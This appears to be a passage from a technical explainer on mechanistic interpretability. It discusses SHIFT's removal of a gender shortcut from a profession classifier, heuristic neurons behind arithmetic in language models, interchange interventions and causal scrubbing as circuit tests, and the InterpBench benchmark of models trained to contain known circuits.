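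The published circuit is also a simplification. Attention in layer 3 writes a signal to the list-depth channel that is similar to the one from layer 2. The team removed the layer-3 signal from the circuit by hand and rescaled the layer-2 signal to compensate. To test this change, they replaced the layer-3 signal in the model with a linear function of the layer-2 signal. The loss on pretraining data rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer-3 signal to zero. The layer-3 signal therefore mostly amplifies the layer-2 signal, which the circuit already includes.

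### A classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut in a model and removed it. They built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each ideally standing for one concept.

Researchers turned two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, into classifiers by training a final layer to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A separate test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

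Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on the training biographies. The features with the largest effects form the circuit, which had 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers then interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set the irrelevant features to zero in the classifier and, in a further version, also retrained the final layer on the same biased data.

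The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier outputs the label that the training pattern pairs with the person's gender, so 50 per cent means the output is unrelated to gender. "Worst" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
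| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
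| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

These figures show how far the original classifier relied on gender. If *a* is its accuracy on the two groups it saw in training and *d* is its accuracy on the other two, its profession accuracy is (*a* + *d*)/2. Its gender figure is (*a* + 1 − *d*)/2, because on the unfamiliar groups a wrong profession prediction matches the person's gender. For Pythia, *a* is about 99 per cent and *d* about 24 per cent. A classifier that used only gender would score 100 and 0 per cent. After SHIFT and retraining, *a* is about 95 per cent and *d* about 91 per cent.

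Removing random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the choice of features. For Pythia, choosing features by human judgement worked as well as or better than choosing them automatically with the balanced labels. For Gemma, human judgement did slightly worse. The concept bottleneck, a classifier that uses only how closely a text relates to each concept on a list, also beat SHIFT on Gemma until the researchers retrained the final layer. Retraining did not bring the bias back, although gender still predicted every label in the data, presumably because gender was no longer easy to extract from what remained.

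The training biographies gave no way to tell whether the classifier used gender or profession. Marks and colleagues could still find the right features because they estimated each feature's effect with the rest of the classifier running, rather than in a heavily ablated network where features might take on new roles. However, the method needs a person to recognise the cue. Gender is easy to recognise, but a subtler cue might look relevant to the task.

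### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A model may also combine so many partial rules that it is hard to say whether it uses a shortcut at all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, chiefly Llama-3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and described the models as using a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic, for its comparison task, as a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule.

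In the arithmetic circuit, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer there. The circuit has a faithfulness score of 0.96 under mean ablation. In each of the later MLPs, 200 neurons, or about 1.5 per cent, are enough to keep the score high.

Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little to the score of every number that fits its pattern, and the right answer has the highest total. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, for instance, 16 are even, and only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8.

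Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one pattern, then tested the account with two knockout experiments in the full model. In the first, they set all the neurons for a single pattern to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they removed neurons whose patterns matched a particular prompt, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

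These are good tests because the account predicts which prompts should be harmed. They support the claim that the neurons matter in the way their patterns suggest, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons form an unordered bag, because knocking out one part of a systematic procedure can also harm only the prompts that need that part. The account also explains the model's errors rather poorly. Prompts that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, and those neurons gave only slightly less total support to the correct answer.

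Later studies found more structure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) represents each number as a point on a helix and proposes that the model combines the helices of two numbers into a helix for their sum. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices of the two numbers, while those in layers 19 to 27 mainly read the helix of the sum and write to the output. The paper does not establish how the model combines the helices, and it allows that this could be one of several methods. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models work digit by digit. A neuron that responds to the last digit could be part of that procedure and still count as a heuristic in the earlier classification, so the accounts may partly describe the same neurons at different levels.

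*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. The important neurons for the three formats overlapped most when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 per layer. The shared neurons usually had the same kind of pattern in each format, so the heuristics do not depend on one way of writing the problem.

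A model's arithmetic may still depend on the size of the numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, the last digit of each number could be read from the activations, but the last digit of their sum hardly could. Even when the model represented numbers better, its accuracy collapsed on longer additions. These results are more consistent with a set of local rules than with a general procedure. But the paper points out that longer additions test both how well the model represents the numbers and how well it adds them.

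### Separating the cue from the required information

The first two cases are more convincing than the arithmetic case because the researchers had inputs where the cue and the required information led to different answers.

| Model | Cue | Required information | Inputs that separate them | What the full model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket model | Share of opening brackets | Nesting depth | Long nested lists, stray brackets | Makes the errors that the cue predicts |
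| Profession classifier | Gender | Profession | Male nurses, female professors | Mostly follows the cue |
| Arithmetic models | Many numerical patterns | Exact result | No clean set, though longer numbers help | Loses accuracy on longer numbers |

A researcher should run both the circuit and the full model on such inputs. It helps to include every combination of cue and required information, as the balanced biographies did, because a model may use both. The Pythia classifier classified about a quarter of the unfamiliar cases correctly, so it had also learned something about profession.

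The circuit and the full model can give the same answers on these inputs even if the model stores the cue somewhere other than the proposed location. Testing the location requires changing the proposed variable inside the full model.

### Swapping one value inside the model

An interchange intervention runs a model on one prompt, the base, while some of its nodes take the values they have on another prompt, the source. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, write the result as

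IntInv(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*)

which is the output of model *M* on base *b* when the nodes *V* have the activations that *s* produces. This is resample ablation applied to a chosen variable. The researcher first writes down a simple model of the task, makes the same swap in it, and checks whether the language model's answer changes in the same way.

Suppose a researcher working on the pronoun version of IOI thinks a group of nodes carries the first name's gender. In the base prompt, Leo appears first and Alex second. Both are male, so the right answer is "him". The table shows what should happen if those nodes carry the gender of only one name and the model uses it.

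| Source prompt | Nodes carry the first name's gender | Nodes carry the second name's gender, used in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Rita, then Alex | Answer moves towards "her" | No change |
| Leo, then Mia | No change | Answer moves towards "him" |

The nodes outside the group keep running on the base prompt, so they can still cancel or override the signal. A node that became a gender detector only after pruning would fail this test, because in the full model its activation would be the same for Leo and Rita, so swapping it would change nothing.

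The source of the replacement activations affects what the test can find. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the nodes that carry the name unchanged. A circuit could therefore omit the step that copies the name and still pass. Gao and colleagues found that tests using such swaps were much easier to pass than those using mean ablation, and led to less satisfactory circuits.

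A successful swap can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of its neurons. But they copied activations at the final position, from the layers where the answer emerges, so the copied activations may have delivered the answer regardless of which method produced it.

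More generally, several simple models can predict the same changes. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* searches for variables that respond correctly to interchange, and states that its results do not single out one mechanism. An intervention can also change the output through a normally dormant pathway, a problem that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, drawing on earlier work on swapping parts of an activation. Swaps are therefore most informative when a rival explanation predicts a different result, as in the pronoun example.

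### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends the test to everything that is equivalent or irrelevant according to the explanation. Gao and colleagues describe two conditions. If two values of a node have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping one for the other should not harm performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any other value it takes on pretraining data should work equally well.

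The bracket circuit shows why the first condition is useful. If the list-depth channel records whether a list is nested, swapping its value between any two nested lists should not change the answer. But in the invented example, moving the value 0.10 from the long nested list into the short one changes the answer from a double to a single bracket. This reveals dilution even if nobody thought to test long lists. It is better to describe the channel as recording the average number of opening brackets, which allows swaps only between texts with the same average.

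Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully meet these conditions. To test the first condition, they forced each node to take one of two values. This often preserved performance, but the results were noisy, and some nodes needed more than two values. One node, for example, distinguished between text outside a list, inside a single list and inside a nested list. In early experiments, the second condition alone was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

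The full test is arguably too strict. Scrubbing may draw each node's value from a different text, which can upset the balance among many nodes whose small effects normally offset one another. An explanation that treats these nodes as irrelevant is slightly wrong, because the model depends on their coordination, but it may still be right about what decides the answer. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish this explanation from one that had the wrong cue.

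Gao and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They argue that mean ablation loses fairly little, but that full confidence in a circuit will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing. A sensible compromise is to report how much each kind of swap lowers performance. It also matters how much the explanation claims, because an explanation in which every value has its own meaning and nothing is irrelevant permits no swaps, so it passes the test without explaining anything.

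### Models built to contain a known circuit

All these tests would be easier to judge if researchers knew the right circuit in advance. For ordinary transformers, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that there is no known, established way to obtain a circuit that is unique or provably correct. Researchers can instead build a model around a circuit they have chosen.

Models compiled with Tracr implement their programs exactly but are unlike trained models, because most of their weights and activations are zero. InterpBench contains 86 small, more realistic models trained to implement known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr circuits and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

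Gupta and colleagues train each network with interchange interventions. They assign each variable in the program to particular nodes, make the same swap in the program and the network, and penalise any difference between the outputs. Nodes outside the intended circuit can still contribute to the answer, so the researchers also swap the activations of those nodes and penalise any departure from the correct output. They train until the network passes both kinds of swap on every validation example.

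When the circuit is known, we can grade a discovery method by whether it ranks the circuit's edges above the others. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods this way on 16 models. ACDC did clearly better than pruning with learned node masks, although earlier comparisons on manually found circuits had shown no clear difference between the two. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while its simpler predecessor, EAP, did poorly. This ranking may not hold for ordinary models, because the 16 models are tiny, each performs only one task, and their very small gradients may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

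Researchers can use known circuits to test the scores that rate circuits, as well as the methods that search for them. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench circuits and four published ones, and replaced some of the parts without changing the size. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the lower KL divergence from the model also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. With resample ablation, the circuit with the lower divergence gave the model's answers less often in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs of altered InterpBench circuits, depending on the task. For circuits that automatic methods found in four pretrained-model tasks, the figure was 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, depending on the method.

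Zero ablation produced the worst failures. On one InterpBench task, an altered circuit scored better than the known one in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and in those cases it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. The benchmark is probably part of the reason. Its training allows nodes outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount, and Gupta and colleagues had already found that zeroing such nodes affects the output. Geng and colleagues also measured agreement under resample ablation, which favours circuits that work with that kind of replacement.

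They then examined 100 of the wrong rankings and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the rankings on both the original and new prompts, so the choice between two unchanged circuits can depend on the signals outside them. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair of circuits, so the result does not establish that a typical restoration would correct a ranking.

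A benchmark for shortcut circuits would need models that contain, alongside the true mechanism, a cue that a shortcut could use. InterpBench leaves little for a shortcut to use, because its training makes the nodes outside the circuit nearly constant on the task's inputs. A method could therefore get a top score on InterpBench and still choose shortcuts in ordinary models. No established benchmark appears to include such a cue deliberately.

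Building such a test model seems feasible. A network could learn to choose a pronoun by the first name's gender while also tracking the second name's gender for another task. It would need at least two tasks because choosing the pronoun alone would not train it to track the second name. The discovery set would contain only pairs of names with opposite genders, and the grade would depend on which name the recovered circuit uses. Gupta and colleagues already propose training models with several circuits each, though their aim is realism.
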